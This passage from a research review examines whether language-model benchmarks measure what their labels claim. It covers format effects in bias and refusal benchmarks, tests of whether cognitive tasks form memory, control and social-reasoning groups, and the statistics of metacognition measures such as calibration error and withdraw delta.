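
The labels might also have performed badly because format matters more than content. Desai and colleagues tested this first with bias benchmarks that report separate results for gender and race. If gender bias is a real trait, a model's ranking on one test of gender bias should predict its ranking on another. But results for different groups on the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than results for the same group on different benchmarks. The average correlations differed by 0.72. Campbell and Fiske's data on schoolchildren showed the same pattern.

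The second test used the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The researchers sorted them into three formats: multiple choice, written answers that must match a reference, and written answers that another language model grades. They ran a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format. Both predicted the correlation, but the coefficient for format (0.275) was about twice the one for concept (0.138).

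They repeated the regression after sorting the benchmarks into only two formats, those graded by a language model and all others. The coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058, so sharing a concept no longer predicted any extra agreement.

This second version is weaker evidence than it looks, because format and concept almost coincide. Language models grade nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so dividing the benchmarks by who grades them is nearly the same as dividing refusal from capability, which is a difference of concept. The concept variable then mostly captures the remaining difference between reasoning and comprehension, and the study had already found that capability labels like these don't separate.

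Only one benchmark separates topic from question format. It tests refusal with multiple-choice questions, and its rankings group with those of other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with those of the other refusal tests. Its rankings correlate at 0.50 with those on the law-school logic puzzles. This is a good example of a method effect, but only one case. The effect may also partly explain why the refusal benchmarks agreed so poorly. In Ai2's analysis, by contrast, six benchmarks of jailbreaks and harmful requests all correlated between 0.84 and 0.91 with a single safety dimension.

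The grading effect doesn't depend on a particular grader. Replacing the default grading model with a different one for four benchmarks didn't change the difference between the coefficients for format and concept. But benchmarks graded by a language model also share other features, such as longer answers, that may be the real cause.

The results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues may contain another method effect. Besides refusal strictness and truthfulness, they found a factor they named contextual harm. Two benchmarks define it: a standard test of refusing harmful requests and a test of health questions. These have little obvious content in common, but they are the only two of the eight benchmarks that the researchers scored by searching responses for set phrases. The factor could therefore reflect how models word their refusals rather than how they handle harm.

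### What BBQ measures

BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct because the text doesn't include that information. A model that relies on stereotypes might choose John, but so might a model that reasons carelessly. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers usually report accuracy.

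Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ's accuracy score fits better under a label other than bias. They took the average strength of its correlations with reasoning benchmarks and subtracted the average strength of its correlations with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy is closer to reasoning. To check that the test doesn't simply favour capability labels, they applied it to the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, which was much closer to its own label than to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension (differences of −0.52 to −0.62).

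The researchers tested BBQ because it had loaded on the reasoning factor in the 2023 factor analysis, so they were testing a prediction on new data. A similar result for DecodingTrust-Fair is less convincing, because they chose to test it after noticing that it correlated highly with knowledge benchmarks in the same dataset. In this benchmark, models predict from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the fairness score is based on how much the predictions differ by race and gender. A model that knows more about real inequality may show larger gaps and so get a worse score.

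The case for relabelling BBQ as a reasoning benchmark also needs some qualification. Bias benchmarks correlate weakly with one another, so even a moderate correlation with reasoning benchmarks could move one out of the bias category. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks also rank models similarly, so BBQ accuracy may track general capability rather than reasoning in particular.

Ai2's results fit that reading. BBQ correlated 0.85 with the dimension Ai2 calls general reasoning and −0.06 with the safety dimension. The general-reasoning dimension correlated 0.97 with MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that also requires a lot of knowledge. Evidence from two sets of models therefore indicates that BBQ accuracy reflects capability more than bias. Desai and colleagues found that three of the eleven major model releases they examined from between April 2025 and March 2026 reported BBQ accuracy, and two of those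 three reported no other bias benchmark.

### Statistical assumptions and newer models

The item-level gains depend on the one-parameter model's assumption that all questions separate strong from weak AI models equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that sharpness varied about tenfold within each of their eight safety benchmarks, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal sharpness for all eight. The simpler model still had the better BIC, a criterion that penalises complexity more heavily, for seven of them. Some of the gains in the table may therefore come from unequal sharpness rather than separate traits.

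The two kinds of analysis can diverge considerably for a single pair of benchmarks. Rankings on CALM, a bias benchmark, and the database-matching test had a correlation of 0.57, yet the gain from separate traits was 0.063, as large as the average gain for refusal and over-refusal. Desai and colleagues treat neither analysis as decisive for individual pairs.

The number of models is another concern. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks often produced unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed. The simulations did not test the exact method behind the table, but 53 models of very different sizes is the kind of sample the researchers warn about.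 The rank correlations don't rely on the assumptions of item response theory, so the finding that capability labels make no difference is better supported than any single gain in AUC.

The main results also held for newer models. The researchers split their sample into 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and eight of nine results met the same criteria in both halves. The difference between same-label and different-label correlations for capability stayed within 0.01 of zero. The gap in agreement between capability and safety labels grew from 0.21 to 0.38, and the advantage of format over concept in the two-format regression grew from 0.43 to 0.84. The ninth result, the check on OR-Bench, still favoured its own label in both halves, but the confidence intervals included zero.

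The correlation between refusal and over-refusal weakened from −0.51 among the older models to −0.30 among the newer ones. This would happen if newer models differed less in their willingness to refuse, or more in their discernment, but with so few models in each half the change could also be chance.

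## Do tasks for executive function, memory and social reasoning form groups in model data?

Researchers have not yet shown that these tasks form groups in model data. In the largest study, language models' scores on human tests of memory, cognitive control, social reasoning and metacognition did not reliably group by faculty. The study would probably have detected groups as distinct as those found in one human sample, but it could have missed less distinct ones. Smaller studies report that models are better at some executive functions than others, but each tested only six to ten models, too few to show whether these functions are separate abilities.

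### Thirteen human tests for 54 models

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) converted 13 human psychology tests into text and gave them to 54 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models came from 23 families and had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters. The researchers sorted the tests into five groups by the human ability each was designed to study.

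| Group | Tests |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Repeating digits forwards or backwards (digit span); deciding whether a letter matches the one two or three places earlier (n-back); remembering letters while checking equations (operation span) |
| Cognitive control | Naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word (Stroop); reporting the central symbol in a row (flanker); responding to one colour and holding back for others (go/no-go) |
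| Episodic memory | Recalling a word list; telling words on a list from related words that were not on it; identifying who provided information in a story |
| Social reasoning | Answering questions about characters with true or false beliefs; following what one person thinks another person thinks, through up to seven levels |
| Metacognition | Rating confidence in answers to two-choice questions; betting one or two sweets on judgements about letter strings |

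Each model received one score per test. For most tests the researchers used accuracy or a similar measure, because scores based on the size of an effect, such as how much a conflicting word lowers accuracy, are often unreliable. Reliabilities ranged from 0.87 to nearly 1 for every test except the betting one (0.52), so measurement error is a much smaller problem than it was in the human studies of executive function.

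The first principal component accounted for 39 percent of the variation and correlated 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. With 13 tests, that share means the average correlation between tests was at most about 0.34, less than half the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found among ordinary benchmarks. Separate faculties should therefore have been easier to detect here. After the researchers removed the effect of model size from every test, the first component still accounted for 27 percent.

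A second dimension narrowly passed parallel analysis, with an eigenvalue of 2.22 compared with 1.82 for shuffled data, but it did not match any of the five groups. In the factor analysis, the second factor contrasted n-back and flanker with betting and word-list recall, and it changed considerably in some of the samples that Hou and colleagues drew by resampling families.

The simplest check is to compare correlations within and between groups. The 13 tests form 78 pairs, 11 within a group and 67 between groups. On average, within-group correlations were 0.02 lower than between-group correlations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 lower to 0.07 higher. For example, digit span correlated 0.08 with n-back, another working-memory test, but 0.44 with Stroop, a test of cognitive control. Correcting for unreliability barely changed the average difference.

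### Predicting the scores of an unseen family

Hou and colleagues also tested whether the groups help to predict how a new model family will perform. For the Gemma family's Stroop score, the procedure would work like this:

1. Set the Gemma models aside. Using the average scores of the other 22 families, calculate a general dimension from the 12 tests other than Stroop, and estimate how well it predicts Stroop.
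2. Predict the Gemma family's Stroop score from its position on that general dimension.
3. Predict the score again, this time adding the family's results on flanker and go/no-go, after removing whatever the general dimension already explains in them.
4. Repeat this for every family and every test, and compare the errors of the two kinds of prediction.

If cognitive control is a distinct ability in language models, a model family that scores higher on flanker and go/no-go than expected from its general level should also do so on Stroop. Predictions of a family's score on one test should then be more accurate when they use its scores on the other tests in the group as well as its general level.

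The average error fell from 1.563 to 1.515, a gain of 3.02 percent, but the 95 percent interval ran from −5.85 to 6.01 percent. To see whether the choice of groups mattered, the researchers repeated the analysis for every possible way of dividing the 13 tests into three groups of three and two groups of two:

13! / (3!³ × 2!² × 3! × 2!) = 600,600

About 88,000 of these groupings (14.62 percent) did at least as well as the cognitive one. So the labels from psychology did better than most random groupings, but not by enough to rule out luck.

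The small gain is fragile because it depends on the two metacognition tests and on a single model family, DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models. The errors also look large, since always guessing the average would normally give an error of roughly 1 on standardized scores. A few unusual scores may therefore have strongly influenced the result.

The cognitive labels might have been the problem, so Hou and colleagues tried two other ways of grouping the tests. Grouping them by response format gave a gain of 4.63 percent, slightly more than the cognitive labels gave, but the interval also included zero. Grouping them by their correlations among the training families gave a gain of only 0.80 percent, so groups that fit one set of families did not clearly help to predict another.

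### What the study could have missed

An interval that includes zero is weak evidence against the groups, because this method would often produce such an interval even if the groups were real. Hou and colleagues simulated 100 sets of scores in which correlations within groups were about 0.16 higher than correlations between groups, as in one of their human samples. The interval for the gain excluded zero in only 26 of them.

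The comparison with random groupings was much more sensitive. In 97 of the 100 simulations, at most 5 percent of random groupings did as well as the true one. The models' figure of 14.62 percent would therefore be surprising if their scores grouped as strongly as that human sample's. A figure above 5 percent would occur about 95 percent of the time if the labels were meaningless, but it occurred in only 3 percent of the simulations. It is therefore about 30 times as likely with meaningless labels, though this ratio is rough because it depends on only three simulated cases.

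Weaker groups could still exist. Hou and colleagues say their result is not evidence that the cognitive groups are equivalent to random ones, and can't show that models lack these abilities. They designed the simulation after seeing the main results.

A more serious problem is that the memory tests barely test memory. In the word-list test, people hear 16 words several times and recall more of them each time. The models could still see the list, and they recalled 13.5 words on the first trial, compared with 7.2 for people, but did not improve afterwards. Earlier material also stays visible in all three working-memory tests. A model can do well on these tests by finding and copying text, so the results are weak evidence about whether memory tasks would form a group if models had to retain information without seeing it.

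The study also included no closed models, and only three of its 54 models reasoned at length before answering. On n-back, only these three distinguished true matches from misleading near-matches better than people did. If reasoning helps with some tests more than others, it could change which tests group together, so the results may not apply to leading models.

Closed models seem to share at least one weakness. Neuroscience News describes a 2026 study in which GPT-4o scored 91 percent on the Stroop task with very short lists of words but 15 percent with lists of 40. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also failed on long lists. But a single test can't show how abilities group, and these figures don't show whether the models had trouble ignoring the words or just lost their place in a long list.

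### Do people's scores form these groups?

No sample of people has taken all 13 tests, so Hou and colleagues compared models with people on smaller sets. In the most useful sample, 345 people from Eisenberg and colleagues' self-regulation study took two of the working-memory tests and all three cognitive-control tests. Among these people, correlations between tests in the same group were on average 0.16 higher than correlations between tests in different groups. Among the models, same-group correlations on these five tests were 0.02 lower than different-group correlations.

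This looks like a difference between people and models, but its confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.37. The clearest contrast is in the correlation between digit span and n-back, which was 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models. Both tests were highly reliable in models, so measurement error does not explain the lower figure.

In another sample, 409 people took operation span and two tests of episodic memory. The result depended on how the researchers scored one of the memory tests, in which people reject words that resemble those on a list. With the original score, which counts false recognitions, the two memory tests correlated less with each other than with operation span, even in people. With a score that gives equal weight to each type of word, the memory tests grouped much more strongly in people than in models. With simple accuracy, the difference between people and models was too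 uncertain to interpret.

Two further samples had one test per group, so they can only show whether tests from different groups correlate more in models than in people. The correlation was higher in models for five of the six pairs, but the difference was reliable only for digit span and Stroop, which correlated 0.44 in models and 0.06 in people. This is probably because the models varied widely in size, whereas most healthy adults can do both tests.

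### Confidence and bets

Metacognition had the weakest measures of the five groups. In the betting test, a model judges whether a string of letters follows a hidden grammar and then bets one or two sweets on its answer. Of the 54 models, 37 placed the same bet every time, with 29 always betting one sweet and eight always betting two. Some of these models judged the strings well, including Gemma 3 27B, which classified 86.7 percent correctly but always bet one sweet.

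Constant betting is mostly a bias toward one answer label. Hou and colleagues repeated the test with 51 of the models, labeling the two bets A and B and swapping which letter meant the higher bet. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time, whichever bet it stood for, and only seven mostly chose according to the amount. A low score on this test is therefore poor evidence about metacognition.

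In the confidence test, the models answered two-choice questions and rated how sure they were. Metacognitive sensitivity was measured as the probability that a correct answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. It averaged 0.57 in models and 0.71 in people. The models were less accurate than people (66 vs. 72 percent) but more confident on average (86 vs. 79 percent).

The models' token probabilities, meaning the probabilities they assigned to each of the two answer options as the next piece of text, separated correct from wrong answers better than their stated confidence did. In the 41 models with enough usable data, token probabilities scored 0.76 and stated confidence scored 0.57. The median correlation between the two measures within models was only 0.16.

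A model can therefore look good or bad at metacognition depending on whether an evaluator uses its stated confidence, token probabilities or bets. The analysis of groups used stated confidence and bets, and using token probabilities might have changed the metacognition group.

### Three tests of basic cognition

NeuroCognition, the benchmark by Haznitrama and colleagues, has fewer tests and models but includes leading closed systems of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One test is a set of matrix puzzles, in which the model works out the missing item in a grid of patterns. Another tests spatial working memory by having the model open boxes to find hidden tokens, while avoiding boxes it has already ruled out. The third is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard measure of cognitive flexibility. The model must work out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number,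 and the rule changes without warning.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared overall scores with ordinary benchmarks (the correlation of 0.86), and also paired each test with a benchmark that they thought required the same ability. The table shows the correlation for each pair, with the confidence interval for a sample of this size.

| NeuroCognition test | Paired benchmark | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
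|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles, as images | ARC-AGI 2, a set of abstract visual puzzles | 6 | 0.87 | 0.20 to 0.99 |
| Box search, hard text version | Questions about a long passage that the model receives word by word | 10 | 0.43 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| Card sorting, hard text version | Switching between tasks in a conversation | 10 | 0.24 | −0.46 to 0.76 |

Only the matrix puzzles clearly converge. They were also almost unrelated to the average of the ordinary benchmarks (0.09), which is a promising sign of a distinct ability. But both tests are visual puzzles, so they may agree because they share a format, and the data cover only six models. The ability would also be abstract reasoning, not executive function.

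Haznitrama and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations to differences in what the paired tests require. For example, the card-sorting test changes its rule repeatedly, while the conversation benchmark switches tasks only once per item. This is plausible, but if that difference removes most of the agreement, a "cognitive flexibility" score on one test is a poor predictor of performance on another.

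Format also made a large difference within NeuroCognition. Models answered the same text-based matrix puzzles in two ways, by choosing from eight options and by writing their own answer. The ranking of three models changed with the format. On multiple choice, Grok 4 Fast scored 69 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56 and GPT-5 scored 54. On written answers, GPT-5 scored 60.5 percent, Grok 55.5 and Claude 38.5. With 200 puzzles, GPT-5's five-point lead over Grok on written answers could be chance, but Claude's drop of 17.5 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

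The box-search scores depended partly on vision. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it had to read the state of the boxes from an image and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information about the state of the search. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on an easy image version, but the standard deviation across three identical runs was 0.38, so a single run would not have been a reliable measure of its working memory.

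### Strong memory and weak control

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case that executive functions are separable in language models. The researchers gave working-memory tests, a flanker task and the card-sorting test to six open-weight models from three families, using 30 versions of the prompts to reduce the influence of wording.

The models did very well on most of the memory tests. All six could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. On operation span, they scored between 92 and 99 percent, compared with about 53 percent for people. Reversing digits was harder. Accuracy on lists of 15 ranged from zero to 83 percent, though few people could reverse a list that long.

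The models did much worse on the other executive functions. When the surrounding letters conflicted with the central one in the flanker task, they were right only 40 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 96 percent for people. In card sorting, the best of the six scored 52 percent, even with prompts that explained a simple strategy, while healthy adults score about 77 percent. Models often failed to find the rule or soon stopped following it.

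De Langis and colleagues conclude that strong working memory in models does not come with strong control. But this conclusion compares models' average scores with people's, so it doesn't show that the abilities are separate across models. Suppose all models score above the human average on memory and below it on control, but the models with better memory also have better control. The two sets of scores could then correlate perfectly, and a single ability could explain the differences between models.

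The researchers also report no human-like correlation between working memory and the other tests, but six models are too few to establish this. In their published scores, accuracy at reversing 15 digits correlates with card-sorting accuracy at 0.74 for one of the three types of card-sorting prompt and at 0.32 for the other two. Even the 0.74 has a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.97. Tests that nearly every model passes, such as repeating digits, can't establish it either, because their scores barely vary.

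Reasoning models provide more suggestive evidence that the flanker and card-sorting tests depend on different things. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason before answering scored 91 percent on the conflicting flanker trials, compared with 47 percent for the ordinary version, but it was no better at card sorting. However, the reasoning models often failed to finish the card-sorting test within the 30,000-token limit, so at least some of their errors may come from reasoning for too long rather than from inflexibility.

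Newer models also do much better at card sorting. The models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested performed best relative to people on this task, and several reached the human range. The six main models that de Langis and colleagues studied date from 2024. In the published version of their abstract, they write only that models "may have deficits" in attentional control and cognitive flexibility.

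### Misunderstood instructions

A model can also fail a test of executive function because it misunderstands the task. Hou and colleagues report that *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, a 2025 study of eight models by Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis, found that models can fail n-back tasks for this reason rather than because of limited working memory.

For example, a model might compare each letter with the previous one instead of the one three places back, as instructed. It would get many answers wrong even with a perfect record of every letter. People usually practise a test like this first, and an experimenter can correct any misunderstanding. The models in CogBattery had no practice on n-back.

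The models' errors are compatible with this explanation. In the version that requires looking two places back, they wrongly reported a match for 33 percent of ordinary letters, compared with 7 percent for people. Thirty-two models met the minimum standard of reporting a match more often when there was one than when there wasn't, but 19 of them still had a balanced accuracy below 60 percent, where 50 percent is guessing. Some models may have misunderstood the rule, while others may have understood it but failed to apply it.

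Misunderstood instructions can also distort the correlations between tests. If half of the models in a sample misread the n-back instructions, the scores will mostly reflect which models understood them, and n-back may correlate weakly with other working-memory tests for that reason alone. This could explain some of the low correlation between n-back and digit span in CogBattery. Researchers could check for this by having each model restate the rule and apply it to a very short list before the test.

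### Games and question answering

Another way to look for groups is to see which cognitive tests predict performance on other kinds of task. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) compared cognitive tests with two question-answering benchmarks and a set of dialogue games, including Taboo, in which a model has to get another player to guess a word without using certain clues. An early version of the paper covers eight open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

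Tests of logical and causal reasoning correlated with both question answering and games, while planning correlated more strongly with question answering. Working memory and emotional intelligence had statistically significant correlations only with games, and theory of mind correlated more strongly with games than with question answering. Momentè and colleagues conclude that core executive functions and social skills matter more for interaction than for answering isolated questions.

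If this pattern is right, executive function tasks do not form a single group. Momentè and colleagues class both planning and working memory as executive functions, but they are related to different kinds of task. The finding would favour the taxonomies that place planning with reasoning.

The evidence for the pattern is very limited, though. Momentè and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models two tests rank in the same order. Eight models make 28 pairs. Without ties, a correlation is significant at the 5 percent level if at least 23 pairs agree (a tau of 0.64), but not if 22 do (0.57). The order of just two models could therefore determine whether a test "correlates with games".

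They also had only one test for most abilities and none for inhibitory control, so they could not check whether different tests of the same ability give similar results. They call their conclusion about social skills speculative because researchers still lack cognitive tests carefully designed for language models.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are almost the same size and performed similarly on the question-answering benchmarks, but they differed considerably on several interactive games. Interactive tasks may therefore reveal differences that ordinary benchmarks miss. Researchers would need several tests of each proposed ability, in more than one format, to find out whether those differences come from working memory, social skill or something else, such as how well a model follows the rules of a long exchange.

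### Social reasoning

Tests of social reasoning often focus on theory of mind. In a typical false-belief story, someone puts an object somewhere, another person moves it while the first is away, and the test-taker must say where the first person will look for it.

The two social tests in CogBattery give little reason to treat social reasoning as a single ability in models. People answered 98 percent of the false-belief questions correctly, and models 77 percent. But the number of models with perfect scores ranged from 16 to 34 out of 54, depending on how the researchers presented the same 14 stories. When perfect scores are this common, the test's correlations with other tests will usually be weaker.

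The models also did worse than people on the check questions that accompanied the stories, with 30 percent correct compared with 67 percent. A model that gets the belief question right but misses other details may have recognised a familiar type of story, since published test materials may be in its training data. Its score would then be a poor guide to how it reasons about people in new situations.

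The other test asks about nested beliefs at seven levels, starting with what one person thinks, then what one person thinks another thinks, and so on. Accuracy fell less steeply in models than in people as the levels increased. This doesn't mean the models were better at reasoning about such beliefs, because the comparison with factual control questions changed direction from level to level.

Using two scores from one dataset does not solve the problem. Momentè and colleagues, for example, measured theory of mind and the judging of other people's behaviour with the same collection of short stories. If those scores agreed, the shared stories could be the reason. *Do Different Theory of Mind Tasks for LLMs Measure the Same Thing?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Sean Trott, Pamela Rivière and Cameron Jones, addresses whether different tests agree. Hou and colleagues cite it to support their view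 that convergence between tasks needs its own evidence.

### A new battery for five faculties

*A Cognitive Battery for Foundation Models* (2026) describes a much larger set of tests, with 25,390 automatically generated items of 1,138 types. It covers the same five faculties as Google's Kaggle competition. The paper reports no model scores, leaving them for a companion release.

Each faculty has its own benchmark, which becomes harder in controlled steps. For example, the attention items add more distractors, and the social items add more levels of belief about belief. The aim is to compare how a model's accuracy falls as the items get harder with what a theory of the ability predicts. This could reveal more than a single accuracy figure, since two models with the same average may fail at different points.

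But showing that scores fall as a test gets harder is not enough to justify the test's label. Almost any model will do worse with more distractors or more rules, whatever the test measures.

The new battery would be more useful for testing the categories if researchers ran it and an existing set of tests on the same models. If the categories are distinct, for example, scores on its measure of nested beliefs should correlate more strongly with scores on CogBattery's seven-level test than with scores on its own tests of attention or executive function.

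## Is metacognition in language models separate from general ability?

Metacognition in language models seems to be only partly separate from general ability. A model's confidence can become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones while its accuracy stays the same, so this ability, called metacognitive sensitivity, is not the same as accuracy. But which models appear to have it depends on the measure used, and some of the most striking results depend on a handful of errors. There is not yet good evidence for a single metacognitive faculty.

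### What each measure confuses with accuracy

The most common measure of a model's confidence is expected calibration error. It groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result depends on the model's accuracy and overall confidence, as well as on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

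Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and give every answer a confidence of either 90 or 60 percent. Both give 90 percent to four in five of their right answers and two in five of their wrong ones, so they are equally sensitive. Model A gets 80 questions right and Model B gets 50.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 90% confidence | 72, of which 64 right | 60, of which 40 right |
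| Answers at 60% confidence | 28, of which 16 right | 40, of which 10 right |
| Calibration error | 1.6 points | 28 points |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Withdraw delta, if each model withdraws its 60% answers | 40 points | 40 points |

Model B has a much higher calibration error only because it answers fewer questions correctly while reporting the same confidence levels. Reporting 67 percent and 25 percent instead would correct this without making the model any better at spotting its errors. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the reverse case, a model that reports 90 percent confidence in every answer and gets 90 percent of them right. Its calibration error is near zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

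CogBattery scored stated confidence with type-2 AUROC, the chance that a right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. This measure ignores the overall level of confidence, but it tends to rise with ability. Suppose a model chooses between two options and monitors itself perfectly, basing its confidence on all the evidence behind its choice. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, its AUROC will be about 0.66 if it gets 69 percent of questions right (a d′ of 1) and about 0.90 if it gets 93 percent right (a d′ of 3).

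The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which researchers also use to measure metacognitive efficiency in people, corrects for this and would be 1 in both cases. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, show that the correction matters in practice. They tested three models on three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials for each combination of model and task. Across the nine combinations, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. Mistral's model had a higher ratio when judging whether sentences were spoken or written than DeepSeek's had when judging whether sentences were positive or negative, but DeepSeek's had the higher AUROC and a much higher d′.

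The ratio is also limited because it requires a choice between two alternatives, and most benchmark questions are open-ended or have four or more options. Cacioli explains that if researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, they calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of results, which forces the ratio close to 1. Cacioli therefore replaced the ratio with the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier version of Cacioli's paper for the claim that AUROC and the ratio rank models in opposite orders, but in the current version, AUROC and the new measure rank the four models identically.

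The withdraw delta uses decisions instead of ratings. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it. The delta is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones. It doesn't directly depend on accuracy, but it does depend on how readily the model withdraws answers. Suppose a model's internal signal averages one standard deviation higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the model withdraws every answer whose signal is below the midpoint between the two averages, it withdraws 69 percent of its wrong answers and 31 percent of its right ones, a delta of 38 points. With a much lower threshold, it might withdraw 7 percent and 1 percent, a delta of 6 points, even though its signal distinguishes right from wrong answers equally well.

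### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) used the withdraw delta to compare 20 models on 524 questions in six domains. Five domains have the same names as the faculties in Google's Kaggle competition, and the sixth covers regulation before answering. The names describe the questions only loosely. In the executive-function questions, for example, models compare magnitudes such as 0.000999 and 0.00100. In the first five domains, models also had to bet or decline to bet that each answer was right.

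Cacioli describes three response profiles among 20 models. Five models kept at least 95 percent of their answers whether or not they were right, which Cacioli calls blanket confidence. DeepSeek-R1 showed blanket withdrawal, retracting 91 to 99 percent of its answers even though nearly all of them were right. Eight models were selective, with an average delta of at least 15 points. The other six fit none consistently. The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, since moving the cut-offs by five percentage points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models.

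Models' accuracy rankings are reportedly close to the reverse of their sensitivity rankings. GLM-5 came first on accuracy and ninth on sensitivity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came 13th on accuracy and second on sensitivity. These examples suggest that making models more accurate may make them worse at recognising their errors.

The rest of the data don't support an inversion; accuracy and sensitivity look nearly unrelated in this battery. Accuracy and average delta had a weak positive correlation of 0.16. Cacioli publishes both ranks for 12 of the 19 models in the comparison, which excludes DeepSeek-R1. Whatever order the other seven come in, the rank correlation for all 19 must be between about −0.27 and 0.04.

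Cacioli also cited the first versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, a study of four small open models, as outside support for the inversion. In those versions, the models' ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by sensitivity, but the July 2026 version withdraws that result. The automatic scorer had missed many right answers inside longer sentences, which understated one model's accuracy by 13.3 points. With corrected scores, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity is −0.80 on one set of questions and 0.00 on the other.

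### How few errors can carry a result

Strong models make few errors, so the withdrawal rate on their wrong answers can be based on very little data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average delta in the battery (39.4 points), largely because of its 93.0-point delta on the 88 executive-function questions. It got 97.7 percent of these right, which means it got two wrong.

With two errors, the withdrawal rate on wrong answers can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. The published delta fits only one combination, in which Sonnet withdrew both wrong answers and six of the 86 right ones:

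2/2 − 6/86 = 100% − 7.0% = 93.0 points

If Sonnet had kept one of those two wrong answers, its executive-function delta would have been 43.0, and its average over the five domains would have fallen to 29.4, dropping it from first place to fourth. Sonnet withdrew two out of two wrong answers, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 16 to 100 percent for its withdrawal rate, so the 93-point delta is compatible with anything from weak to excellent monitoring. Three-quarters of the answers that Sonnet withdrew in this domain were right.

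Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 each got only one executive-function question wrong, and Claude Opus 4.6 got none wrong, so its delta there is undefined. GLM-5's delta of 59.1 points in social cognition, which Cacioli contrasts with its delta of zero in the metacognition domain, comes from withdrawing three of its five wrong answers. These differences between domains may be real, but with so few errors, chance could easily produce them.

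AUROC has the same weakness. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.919 and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.873. Both got 94.4 percent of 108 questions right, so each score depends on six errors. Moving one error from the bottom of a model's confidence ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by about 0.17, nearly four times the difference between the two models.

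### Monitoring after answering and regulation before it

For each of the 72 questions in the battery's sixth domain, models first chose whether to answer directly for full credit if right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Cacioli found a correlation of 0.17 (95 percent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.57) between how often each model answered directly and its average withdraw delta in the other domains.

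That interval is consistent with both no relationship and a fairly strong one, so it can't show that the two abilities are separate. Cacioli acknowledges this and relies mainly on results from individual models. Sonnet had the highest delta but answered directly 98.6 percent of the time, which Cacioli describes as monitoring without regulation.

Sonnet's behaviour has a simpler explanation. Under these rules, a model should answer directly whenever it has more than a 50 percent chance of being right. Sonnet's average score in this domain was 0.910, so it was right on most questions and answering directly was usually the best choice. A model with perfect self-knowledge might have behaved in almost the same way.

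The delta compares a model's behaviour on right and wrong answers, but the direct-answer rate only counts how often the model answers without asking for a hint. A low rate could mean that the model recognises hard questions or that it asks for hints indiscriminately. A better comparison would test whether models ask for hints on the questions they would otherwise get wrong.

### Response style

A model might keep nearly every answer because it can't detect its errors, or because training taught it to stand by what it says. Psychologists have a similar problem with personality questionnaires, in which some people deny every fault and others exaggerate theirs. Questionnaires therefore include validity scales to detect these response styles before anyone interprets the results.

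*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) built six validity scales for the battery's data. One is the share of wrong answers that a model keeps, and another is the share that it bets on. Others count right answers that it withdraws, or withdrawn answers that at least 85 percent of models kept. The share of wrong answers kept limits how large the delta can be, so a model that keeps 95 percent of them can't have a delta above 5 points, however good its internal signal is.

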